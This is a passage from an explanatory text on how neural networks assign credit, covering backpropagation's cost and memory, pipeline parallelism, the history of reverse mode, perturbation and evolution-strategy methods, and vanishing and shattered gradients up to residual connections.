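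The factor of three is nearly exact for a product of 1,000 numbers, like the chain of weights in the previous section. Computing the product takes 999 multiplications. Computing each of the 1,000 derivatives separately takes 998,000, while a reverse sweep gets them all with 1,996 more than the product itself. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that, in practice, a full gradient often takes four to five times as much computation as the function.

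Backpropagation's efficiency depends on the loss being a single number. Griewank (2012) pointed out in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that although gradients take little computation, Jacobians may not. A Jacobian is the table of rates at which each of several outputs responds to each input. He gave a function with n inputs and m outputs that takes about n + m multiplications to compute, while its Jacobian takes n·m. With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, that is 2,000 multiplications against a million. In a network, reverse mode needs a separate sweep for every output whose rates we want.

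Backpropagation starts from one loss and passes back one list of error signals, so it never has to build a whole Jacobian. In the small network, the Jacobian between the hidden layers has rows (1, 0.5) for b1 and (−1, 1) for b2. The backward sweep multiplies the list (4, −2) by this Jacobian to get (6, 0). Between two layers of 1,000 units, this step takes a million multiplications, while multiplying two such Jacobians together by the standard method takes a billion.

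### What the sweep needs

The gradient formula contains the sending unit's activity, so that activity has to be in memory when the error signal arrives. A computer that only runs the small network can discard a1 and a2 as soon as it has b1 and b2, but to train the network it must keep them until the reverse sweep uses them. Griewank noted that the memory for a reverse sweep therefore grows with the number of operations in the forward pass and can far exceed the memory the forward pass needs.

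Storing the activities takes a lot of memory in large models. In *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) put the stored activities for a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens at 68 gigabytes in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's weights take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the RTX 4090, the consumer graphics processor they used, has 24 gigabytes of memory.

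The usual remedy is to store only the input to each layer and rerun the layer when the error reaches it, which takes roughly one extra forward pass. On the RTX 4090, rerunning a layer was 2.4 to 5.75 times faster than fetching its stored activities from the computer's main memory. Griewank traced the idea to work from the early 1970s and described schemes that rerun parts of the calculation repeatedly, so that the extra memory and time grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

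Backpropagation also needs the slope of every unit, which rules out threshold units. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced them in most of their experiments with logistic units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope of a logistic unit with activity a is a·(1 − a), which is never more than ¼, so products of many such slopes shrink quickly. The sweep cannot pass through any step whose derivatives are unknown, such as a physical measurement or a closed piece of software.

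A ReLU has no slope when its weighted sum is exactly zero, so software has to pick one, usually 0. This can make backpropagation return the wrong slope. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is always 1, but backpropagation returns 0 at x = 0. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Bolte and Pauwels showed that the values backpropagation returns at such points are still good enough to prove that gradient descent on randomly drawn examples converges.

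The backward sweep also reuses the forward weights. The error passing from b1 to a2 is multiplied by 0.5, the same weight that multiplied a2's activity on its way to b1. A computer can read this weight from memory again, but a neuron has no evident way to read the strength of its outgoing synapses.

### Waiting for the return trip

The weights into a1 and a2 can't change until the network has computed b1, b2, the output and the loss, and the error has come all the way back. Changing the later weights early would make the gradients for the weights before them wrong. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from b1 to the output falls from 2 to 1.6. If this happened before the error passed through it, b1 would receive an error signal of 3.2 instead of 4.

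This wait is called update locking. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of locking. Under forward locking, a layer cannot start until the layers before it have finished. Under update locking in the strict sense, a layer cannot update its weights until all later layers have run forward. Under backwards locking, it cannot update them until the error has also returned through those later layers. The paper also uses "update locked" more broadly, to describe a layer in ordinary backpropagation that waits for the whole round trip.

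On a single processor, locking wastes no time, because the processor always has the next layer to compute. Locking becomes a problem when a model is too large for one processor and engineers divide its layers among several. *DeInfoReg* (2025) gives an example in which a network is split across four processors, but every step still has to follow the one before it, so a training iteration takes 17 time units, the same as on one processor. It would take 8 if the four backward steps could overlap, which requires giving each part of the network its own objective.

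Engineers reduce the idle time with pipelines. Gradients from different examples add up, so a batch of examples can be cut into smaller micro-batches. While the second processor works on the first micro-batch, the first processor starts on the second one. If S processors each hold an equal share of the layers and the batch has M micro-batches, the forward passes take M + S − 1 steps and the backward passes take the same again. Each processor is busy for M steps in each direction, so the idle share is:

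(S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

Eight processors in a pipeline are idle 88% of the time with one micro-batch, 47% with eight micro-batches, and 11% with 56. Adding micro-batches of the same size means storing more activities, so reducing idle time this way takes more memory. One common schedule, which *BSIPipe* (2026) describes as the mainstream foundation, alternates forward and backward steps so that each processor can discard activities sooner.

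The formula assumes all the shares take equally long, which is rarely true. Luo and colleagues found that processors training Llama-3.1-8B under current schedules could be idle up to 30% of the time, because some parts of the model take longer than others. Their schedule lets any processor take the next share of the work instead of giving each a fixed set of layers. On eight RTX 4090s it trained models 1.48 to 2.16 times faster than the best existing systems.

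Other schedules delay computing the weight gradients. Earlier layers need only the error signals from later layers, not the gradients for those layers' weights, so a processor can pass its error signals back at once and compute its own gradients later, when it would otherwise be idle. It has to store activities for longer, however, which reduces the memory saved by rerunning layers.

Some systems also relax the wait slightly by running each iteration with weights that are one update out of date while the computer applies the latest gradients in the background. Luo and colleagues cited earlier work showing that a lag of one step does not harm training. Update locking therefore still slows large training runs, but engineering has made the slowdown much smaller than it would be if four or eight processors worked strictly in turn.

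### Many inventors

Backpropagation has no single inventor. Control theorists in the 1950s had the adjoint method, which carries sensitivities backward in time along the path of a system such as a rocket. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, a slight generalisation of that method would have produced backpropagation. In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt, who devised the perceptron, wrote about back-propagating errors, but his units had all-or-nothing outputs, so they had no useful slopes.

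The reverse mode in its general form is usually credited to Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at Helsinki. According to Griewank, the idea came to Linnainmaa in 1970, while he was studying how rounding errors build up in long computations. A rounding error is a small change in one intermediate number, so its effect on the final result depends on the same kind of quantity as a hidden unit's error signal. Linnainmaa described the method in a master's thesis in Finnish and published part of it in English in 1976, but he did not present it as a way to compute gradients efficiently, and it drew little response. Griewank also credited Gerardi Ostrowski with using reverse mode in models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa.

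Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, developed the idea in the early 1970s and set it out in his 1974 dissertation. He had trouble publishing it, and his paper applying it explicitly to neural networks appeared only in 1982. Others reached reverse mode by different routes. Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 while writing software that generates efficient code for derivatives, and Baur and Strassen did so while studying the minimum number of operations that algebraic calculations require. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about the same amount of computation as the function.

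In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of the procedure. During a dispute over credit in 2020, Hinton wrote, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation", as Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reported. In the mid-1980s, he and his colleagues contributed experiments showing that hidden units trained by backpropagation develop useful features.

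### What the hidden units learned

The XOR network in the first section had a hidden unit designed by hand to come on when both inputs were on. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with the same layout from random weights, and it reached a different solution after 558 passes through the four examples. Its hidden unit came on when neither input was on and switched the output off. The direct connections from the inputs switched the output off when both inputs were on.

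The symmetry task was harder. The network had six inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to detect whether the second half of the pattern mirrored the first. It learned to do this with only two hidden units after 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns. One hidden unit had incoming weights of about 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Inputs in mirrored positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so they cancelled in a symmetrical pattern. The sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so a left half could cancel only the right half that mirrored it. The other hidden unit had the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical pattern switched on one of the two units, which switched the output off. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of such an economical solution.

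Their best-known experiment used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to name the person or people who fitted. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about who resembled whom. These units fed a layer of six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, one hidden unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another showed the person's generation and a third the branch of the family. None of the examples specified these features. The other hidden units mostly ignored nationality, so an English person and the matching Italian produced similar activity in them, and what the network learned about one family helped with the other.

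The network also gave correct answers for the four facts left out of training. Four facts are a very small test, and both families were designed to have the same structure, so this result alone is weak evidence of how well such networks handle new cases. It does show that a gradient from the final output was enough to give hidden units meaningful roles.

The experiments also eased a worry about gradient descent, which can get stuck at weights where every small change raises the loss, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. This happened twice in hundreds of XOR runs. Both networks had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, and they kept answering 0.5 for two of the four patterns however long training continued. In other tasks, Rumelhart and colleagues rarely saw networks get stuck far from the best solution, except when they had barely enough connections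 for the task. Adding a few more connections usually solved the problem. The hardness proof that Blum and Rivest published two years later concerns worst cases, and these tasks were evidently not among them.

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that backpropagation, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". But they thought its success made it worth looking for more biologically plausible ways to do gradient descent.

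## Learning from one broadcast signal

Backpropagation computes a separate error signal for every hidden unit, which requires a backward pass, stored activities and the slope of each unit's activation function. Trial-and-error learning needs none of these. It makes random changes to the network, checks whether the loss rose or fell, and assigns every change the same credit or blame for the result. The teaching signal is a single number sent to all units. In a brain, a chemical such as dopamine, which reaches many neurons at once, could carry this signal.

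We can try this on the small network by adding random noise to its four hidden activities. Each noise value comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.01. Suppose the draws are 0.01, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.01. The output falls from 3 to 2.98 and the loss from 2 to 1.9602, a change of −0.0398. The estimate of a unit's error signal is:

estimate = (change in loss) · (unit's noise) / σ²

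| Unit | Noise | Estimated error signal | True error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.01 | −3.98 | 6 |
| a2 | 0.02 | −7.96 | 0 |
| b1 | −0.02 | 7.96 | 4 |
| b2 | 0.01 | −3.98 | −2 |

The estimates for b1 and b2 have the right sign. The estimate for a1 has the wrong sign because the loss fell even though a1's noise alone would have raised it, and a2 gets a large credit even though it has no effect. a1 and b2 get the same estimate because they drew the same noise and received the same signal.

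### Why the estimate is right on average

Let z be a unit's noise divided by σ, so that z has variance 1. If the noise is small, the change in loss is σ times the sum of every unit's δ times its z. The estimate for unit i is then:

estimate = (δ of i) · (z of i)² + sum over all other units j of (δ of j) · (z of i) · (z of j)

The average of z² is 1, and the average of a product of two independent z values is 0. The other units' effects therefore average to zero, and the average of the estimate is δ of i.

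They vanish only on average, though. For Gaussian noise, z² has variance 2 and each product of two different z values has variance 1. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

variance = (sum of all squared error signals) + (δ of i)²

In the small network, the squared error signals add up to 36 + 0 + 16 + 4 = 56. For b2, whose true signal is −2, the single-trial variance is 56 + 4 = 60, so the standard deviation is about 7.7. Averaging over n trials divides the variance by n, so it takes 15 trials for the standard error to fall to 2, the size of the signal. After 15 trials, the average still has the wrong sign about one time in six. For a1, which has the strongest signal at 6, the standard error falls to the size of the signal after only about three trials.

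If a network has n hidden units with error signals of equal size, the variance of the estimate is n + 1 times the squared signal, so we need to average n + 1 trials to reduce the variance to the squared signal. With a million units, this rough estimate of one gradient takes about a million forward passes, while backpropagation computes the gradient exactly in one forward and one backward pass.

### What to perturb

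Adding noise to activities is called node perturbation. Once a unit has an estimate of its error signal, the gradient for each incoming weight is computed as in backpropagation. Weight perturbation adds the noise to the weights themselves. The small network has eight weights, and their squared gradients add up to 156. For the weight from a1 to b2, whose gradient is −2, the variance of the estimate is 160, so weight perturbation takes 40 trials to reach the precision that node perturbation reaches in 15. The gap widens in larger networks because the number of weights grows faster than the number of units. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them.

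Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to units whose output is itself random. Each unit outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is a logistic function of its weighted sum. A reward r goes to every unit, and each weight changes by:

change in w = η · (r − b) · (y − p) · x

Here y is the unit's output, x is the input on the connection, η is the learning rate and b is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The difference y − p serves as the noise. Williams called rules of this family REINFORCE and proved that, when all weights share one learning rate, their average update follows the gradient of the expected reward.

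The proof is short for one unit with an input of 1. If the average reward is r₁ when the unit outputs 1 and r₀ when it outputs 0, the expected reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, which changes with the weighted sum at the rate p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). The average of r·(y − p) is p(1 − p)r₁ − (1 − p)p·r₀, which equals that rate. Subtracting a baseline from r doesn't change this average because y − p averages zero.

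The baseline greatly affects the noise, however. In the small network, multiplying each unit's noise by the loss instead of the change in the loss would still give the right average. But the estimate for b2 would have a variance of about 40,000 and need some 10,000 trials instead of 15. Williams's theory gave no way to choose the best baseline, but his experiments convinced him that one that tracked recent rewards could greatly speed up learning. Even so, he found REINFORCE "generally very slow even when it succeeds". He attributed the difference from backpropagation to REINFORCE ignoring the connections between units. Each unit correlates its own output with the reward, without considering its effect even on the units it feeds directly.

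The two methods can be combined. If only the output units are random, backpropagation can carry the credit from their random choices to the hidden layers. Reinforcement learning for language models usually works this way, and the random choices are the sampled tokens.

*Gradients without Backpropagation* defines the forward gradient as a random direction in weight space multiplied by the exact rate at which the loss changes along it. This removes the error that comes from using noise of finite size, but the variance formula still applies in full because the direction is random. Fournier, Rivaud and colleagues (2023), in *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?*, got much better results on an image network when they took the directions from small auxiliary networks with local objectives instead of from random noise.

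Evolution strategies make many noisy copies of the whole network, score each copy, and shift the original weights by the score-weighted average of the noise.

| Method | What varies at random | Number broadcast | Credit for one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | every weight | change in loss | number × the weight's noise |
| Node perturbation | every unit's activity | change in loss | number × the unit's noise × slope × input |
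| REINFORCE | every random unit's output | reward minus baseline | number × (output − probability) × input |
| Forward gradient | a direction in weight space | exact rate of change along it | number × the weight's share of the direction |
| Evolution strategies | all the weights, once per copy | each copy's normalised score | average over copies of score × the weight's noise |

### How learning speed falls with size

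A rule that needs many trials to estimate a gradient does not have to learn slowly, because it can take many small, noisy steps and let the noise average out. Its learning speed then depends on how large the steps can be. Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated this speed exactly in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*. They studied a network with N inputs, M outputs and no hidden layer, learning to copy another such network. At the best learning rate for each method, node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of about M, and weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a factor of about N.

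For a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, which Werfel and colleagues simulated, their formulas imply that gradient descent needs about 22 examples to cut the transient error to roughly a third, while node perturbation needs about 590 and weight perturbation about 11,000. All three methods learn at the same speed if the learning rate is small enough, because the noisy part of each step is at right angles to the gradient and hardly affects the loss. But at that rate, gradient descent is as slow as weight perturbation. The ranking was the same in a network with ten hidden units, where weight perturbation failed first as the learning rate rose, followed by node perturbation.

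They called their set-up a kind of worst case because its inputs vary equally in all directions. Random trials should work better on problems that are effectively lower-dimensional, and the 2005 journal version stresses that the factors depend on the inputs and the task. Even so, training time is usually expected to grow with the number of weights for weight perturbation and with the square root of that number for node perturbation. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) took this expectation as its reference.

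*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) compares the two methods on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. After ten passes through the images, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and about 80,000 weights classified 90.2% of new digits correctly when trained with weight perturbation and 97.4% when trained with backpropagation. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached 73.1%. The smaller network eventually reached about 97% with weight perturbation, but only after some 450,000 updates on batches of at least 4,000 images, which is 30,000 passes or more. Weight perturbation can therefore get close to backpropagation's ten-pass accuracy on this task, but it needed thousands of times as much data processing.

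### Noise only where the activity varies

If the number of directions causes the trouble, a rule could add noise along fewer of them. A trained layer's activity varies mostly along far fewer directions than the layer has units. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, estimated these directions during training and added noise only along them. The first layer of their CIFAR-10 network has 16,384 activities, but they added noise along only 512 directions.

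They expected the gradient to lie in the same directions because each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to the sending unit's activity. The accumulated changes to the weights leaving a layer are therefore combinations of that layer's past activity patterns. Apart from what remains of the random starting weights, the next layer responds only to changes in activity along those patterns.

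The gain follows from the variance argument. Let n be the number of activities, d the number of directions with noise, k the number of trials and f the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the d directions. The squared cosine of the alignment angle, the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, is on average about:

- noise in every direction: k / (k + n + 1)
- noise in d directions: f · k / (k + d + 1)

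With 512 trials on that first layer, noise in every direction gives an angle of about 80 degrees. Noise restricted to 512 directions gives about 60 degrees even if only half of the gradient's squared length lies in them. But restricted noise never recovers the rest of the gradient, so in this case its angle cannot fall below 45 degrees, while unrestricted noise would get closer to zero with enough trials. Kang and colleagues saw this effect in training. When trials were frequent, unrestricted noise could match or slightly exceed restricted noise in alignment late in training on CIFAR-10, and it could also be better aligned on ImageNet. Restricted noise still gave higher accuracy in both cases, which they attributed to its larger steps along the true gradient.

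On CIFAR-10, the restricted noise did much better than ordinary noise and came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, in AlexNet, it again beat ordinary noise, using 2,048 directions for the first layer's 193,600 activities, but fell short of backpropagation. Kang and colleagues also varied the width of the CIFAR-10 network 256-fold and found that the number of directions the activity occupies grew much more slowly than the number of units, so the advantage of restricted noise should grow with network size.

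Most of these experiments used more than a single broadcast number. They used noise to learn feedback weights, which then carried all the output errors back, and they trained the output layer with exact gradients. The closest test of a single broadcast number trained a recurrent network with 128 hidden units to repeat five symbols. It trained the recurrent weights by weight perturbation, and the version that restricted the noise to 32 activity directions did best among the perturbation methods.

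### When averaging does not help

Running more trials reduces the noise in an estimate but not its bias. In *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, Ikemoto (2026) encountered this problem with networks whose units fire only when noise pushes them across a threshold. These networks already need many noisy passes per input, 64 in the main experiments, so the trials require no extra passes. For each input, Ikemoto's simplest rule divided the covariance between each unit's firing and the loss by the variance of the firing.

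This rule reached a mean squared error of 0.035 on the small task of learning the sine function, compared with 0.0006 for backpropagation. Raising the number of passes from 16 to 256 made no difference. Ikemoto attributed the remaining error to compressing all of a unit's later effects into the loss. The rule treats the loss as a linear function of each unit's firing and ignores interactions between units that fluctuate at the same time.

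Ikemoto's remedy was to estimate the individual weights instead of reducing everything to one number. A unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the activities that feed it, so correlating the sum with each activity recovers the weight between them. Since weights are the same for every input, the rule can pool the passes for all inputs into one estimate. Ikemoto then sent the output error back through these estimated weights, as backpropagation would through the real ones. The error on the sine task fell to 0.0006, matching backpropagation. On 1,000 training images from MNIST, this method scored 88.7% against 89.1% for backpropagation with two hidden layers, and 86.3% against 88.2% with four. The gap widened because noise from early layers makes later units fluctuate together, which makes the weight estimates less accurate. Rearranging the noise halved the gap at four layers.

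### Thirty trials for billions of weights

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tuned all the weights of large language models with up to eight billion weights, using 30 copies per update, although by the variance argument evolution strategies should fail on models that large. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights.

Their main test was Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that train through backpropagation. All methods processed the same number of training questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

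| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run but used a single group of settings for all the evolution runs, so the comparison does not favor their method. But neither method had an exact gradient. In Countdown, the reward arrives once, after the whole answer, so reinforcement learning also has the temporal credit assignment problem of determining which of many randomly chosen tokens led to the reward. Evolution strategies avoid that problem because each copy of the model keeps the same noise for the whole answer and always picks its most likely token. The result shows that random trials in weight space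 can beat random trials over tokens, but not that they can beat backpropagation when every output has a target.

It is still surprising that the method worked at all. With 30 trials and seven billion weights, the update is within 0.004 degrees of a right angle to the gradient, according to the squared-cosine formula. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in the useful one.

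### Why the useless part of the step does little harm

Dailey and colleagues explained this with a simple model of the reward near the current weights. Because the method normalises the scores, the average step along the gradient does not depend on the number of copies. The random part costs something only where the reward curves downward. In the simplest form, with exact scores and little effect of curvature on them:

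gain per step = η·G − η²·C / (2N)

G is the length of the gradient, N is the number of copies, and C is the sum of the reward's downward curvatures over all directions in weight space. Adding copies shrinks only the second term. Once that term is small, more copies add almost nothing to the gain per step, even if the direction of the update is still inaccurate. When Dailey and colleagues tuned a model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies.

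The formula also explains why earlier results were pessimistic. If the reward curves equally in all n directions, C is proportional to n, so the largest useful step shrinks as the network grows, as Werfel and colleagues found. If the reward curves in only a few directions, C is proportional to the number of those directions instead, and the billions of flat directions don't shrink the step.

There is evidence for such flatness in pretrained models. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions that tuning needs. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) reports that BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights, has an intrinsic dimension of 1,037 and 1,200 on two tests of whether sentences mean the same thing. Across several models, gradient-free methods needed fewer steps to match ordinary gradient descent when the intrinsic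 dimension was lower, sometimes even when the model was larger. Qiu and colleagues had suggested low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason for their result.

Dailey and colleagues found that partway through tuning, all 30 copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. In a space with billions of dimensions, random noises of the same scale have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers all the scores by a similar amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss, much as Williams's baseline would, and copies that moved along the gradient still score higher than the others. Averaging then reduces the damage from noise, so that with their settings, the random part of an update lowers the score about 1/120 as much as the noise in a single copy does.

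Smaller noise produced some copies better than the original, but the model learned more slowly. The reward is jagged at very fine scales, which hid the differences between good and bad directions when the noise was small. Updating along only the best copy's direction, scaled down to the size of a normal update, also worked less well than the weighted average.

Dailey and colleagues reproduced the effect in a 60,000-weight network learning MNIST from random weights, so it does not require pretraining. But pretraining probably explains much of the success with language models. Before tuning, adding noise to the seven-billion-weight model barely changed its average score, and after 100 updates the same noise consistently lowered it. The flat region was therefore a property of the starting weights, which backpropagation had produced. The experiments on language models all began from similarly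 pretrained weights, so they provide little evidence about whether a broadcast score could have built the features.

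## Why credit fades, grows or becomes noise over many layers

Backpropagation computes every error signal exactly, without the noise of random trials. The signal can still be nearly useless to the early layers of a deep network, because every later layer changes it on the way back. Over many layers, it can shrink to almost nothing, grow very large, or keep its size but become nearly unrelated to the signals for similar inputs.

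### The error signal as a product of Jacobians

The backward sweep multiplies the list of error signals by one Jacobian for each layer it passes. Each entry of a Jacobian is the weight of one connection times the slope of the unit it feeds. For an early layer l in a network with L layers, this gives:

δ at layer l = (δ at the output) · J(L) · J(L − 1) · … · J(l + 1)

Here J(k) is the Jacobian between layer k and the layer before it.

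If each layer has one unit, every Jacobian is a single number. Ten factors of 0.25 multiply to about one millionth. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000. These last two products differ by a factor of about 500 million, even though each layer's factor is only 10% away from 1.

With more units per layer, a Jacobian can lengthen lists of error signals in some directions and shorten them in others. Its singular values are the factors by which the length changes in these directions. In the small network, the Jacobian between the hidden layers, with rows (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1), has singular values of 1.5 and 1. It turns the list (1, −2) into (3, −1.5), which is 1.5 times as long, and (2, 1) into (1, 2), which has the same length. Across 50 such layers with every unit on, the error signals (4, −2) would grow about 20,000-fold.

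If the error signals in the first layers are a millionth the size of those in the last layers, the weight updates there are tiny too, so a learning rate that suits the last layers leaves the first layers close to their random starting weights. If the signals in the first layers are 14,000 times larger, the same learning rate changes those layers so much that the loss will probably rise.

### Hochreiter's diagnosis

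In a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) traced slow learning to this product. The thesis was mainly about recurrent networks, which process sequences, with each time step acting like another layer. Hochreiter noted that the error may also have to pass through many layers in a network without loops.

Logistic units in his experiments mostly had activities between 0.2 and 0.8, and the average slope over that range is 0.22. The starting weights were typically about 0.1 in size, so each step along a single route multiplied the error by 0.022. In a network of 16 units, each further step multiplies the number of routes by 16, but their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the sum grows only about fourfold. By this estimate, the error shrinks to about 9% of its size at each step and to about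 a billionth after nine steps.

Larger weights alone don't solve the problem, because they push logistic units towards 0 or 1, where the slope is even smaller. If the product is too large, each update changes the weight so much that it rarely settles on a good value. Hochreiter concluded that keeping the product near 1 by gradient descent is difficult and slow. One of his remedies was a unit that passes the error back unchanged, an idea later used in the LSTM network.

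### Gradients that keep their size but shatter

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) described a failure in which similar inputs have unrelated gradients, which can't be detected from the size of the gradients. Training usually averages the gradients for many examples. When similar inputs have similar gradients, the average points in a direction that helps all of them, but unrelated gradients largely cancel.

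Balduzzi and colleagues first studied networks with a single input number, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise, a series of unrelated random numbers.

Credit becomes noise because ReLUs switch on and off. A route from the output carries error back only if every unit along it is on. About half the units in a layer are on for any one input, but only about a quarter are on for both of two different inputs. Each extra layer therefore halves the share of active routes that the two inputs have in common. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that with suitably scaled starting weights, the gradient stays the same size at every depth, but the correlation between the gradients for two such inputs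 is 1/2^L for a unit L layers from the output, or about 0.001 for ten layers and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 24.

The ten-layer folding curve from the first section has the same problem without any randomness. Its slope is either 1,024 or −1,024, and it reverses at each of the 1,023 bends, so two inputs a thousandth apart can require opposite changes. Dividing the output by 1,024 would make the slope 1 or −1 but leave every reversal in place.

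Balduzzi and colleagues also found shattering in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In plain networks, the average gradient over a batch of images shrank quickly with depth relative to how much the gradient varied between images. Their theory covers only the start of training, and it assumes that the two inputs switch on largely different units, which is not true of every pair. They expected shattering to lessen as the network learned.

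### Slopes and starting weights

The choice of activation function mainly helps with vanishing gradients. A logistic unit's slope is at most 0.25, so a route through such units shrinks the error unless its weights are larger than 4. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 at zero, and a ReLU has a slope of 1 whenever it is on. Neither prevents exploding gradients, since the weights can still be too large, and the ReLU's switching on and off shatters gradients.

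Linear units don't shatter gradients, but a purely linear network can compute only linear functions. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore built a nonlinear network that starts out linear. They paired ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x) and gave the two opposite weights, so that w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(−x) = w·x. The pair stays linear until training makes the weights no longer opposite. The team trained networks up to 198 layers deep on CIFAR-10. Ordinary ReLU networks got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers they were less accurate than a linear model, which reached 40%. The networks that started out linear did about as well as residual networks, which have extra connections that bypass layers. These were preliminary experiments on very narrow networks, but they are direct evidence that shattering harms training.

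Scaling the starting weights addresses both vanishing and exploding. Suppose a unit feeds N ReLUs through random weights with mean 0 and variance σ². About half of the ReLUs are on, so on average:

variance of δ one layer back = N · σ² · ½ · (variance of δ)

The variance stays constant if σ² = 2/N. With σ² = 1/N, it halves at every layer, so after 50 layers a typical error signal is 34 million times smaller. Glorot and Bengio used the same kind of argument in 2010, and Kaiming He and colleagues adapted it to ReLUs in 2015.

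This scaling holds only at the start, since training changes the weights. It also does not prevent shattering, because the theorem that correlation halves at every layer assumes this scaling.

### Normalisation

Normalisation keeps the signals at a stable size throughout training. Batch normalisation takes a unit's weighted sums over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If all the unit's incoming weights double, the sums and their standard deviation both double, so the result doesn't change. Layer normalisation does the same subtraction and division across the units of a layer, for one example at a time.

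Normalisation addresses vanishing and exploding gradients, but it can make shattering worse. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in a 50-layer ReLU network without normalisation, each unit in the last layer was on either for every input or for none. Such units either act linearly or contribute nothing. With batch normalisation, most units were on for about half of the inputs. This uses the units better, but two inputs then share fewer active routes.

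### Deeper networks that trained worse

By 2015, scaled weights and normalisation had made it possible to train networks with tens of layers, but *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that adding more layers could make the results worse. On CIFAR-10, a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training images. Overfitting could not explain this, because a network that fits its training examples too closely would have a lower training error.

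The result is odd because a deeper network can always match a shallower one. If we copy the shallow network's layers and make every extra layer pass on its input unchanged, the error is the same. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that gradient descent was failing to find a solution that existed.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain why their deeper plain networks trained worse, because the networks used batch normalisation and the backpropagated gradients had healthy sizes. They conjectured that deep plain networks might learn exponentially slowly and left the reason for later study. Shattering, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two years later, would fit a network whose gradients have a normal size but are a poor guide for updating the weights.

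The remedy that He and colleagues proposed is the residual connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to its output:

output = x + F(x)

F is the function that the block computes, usually with two or three layers. If the block does best by passing on its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which should be easier than making several nonlinear layers copy their input. The addition requires no extra weights, so plain and residual networks could have the same size. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each network misclassified.

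| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

At 18 layers, the residual connections made almost no difference to the final error. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error without the connections but lowered it by nearly three points with them. He and colleagues trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, and a combination of their residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification competition.

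### What the added input does to the product

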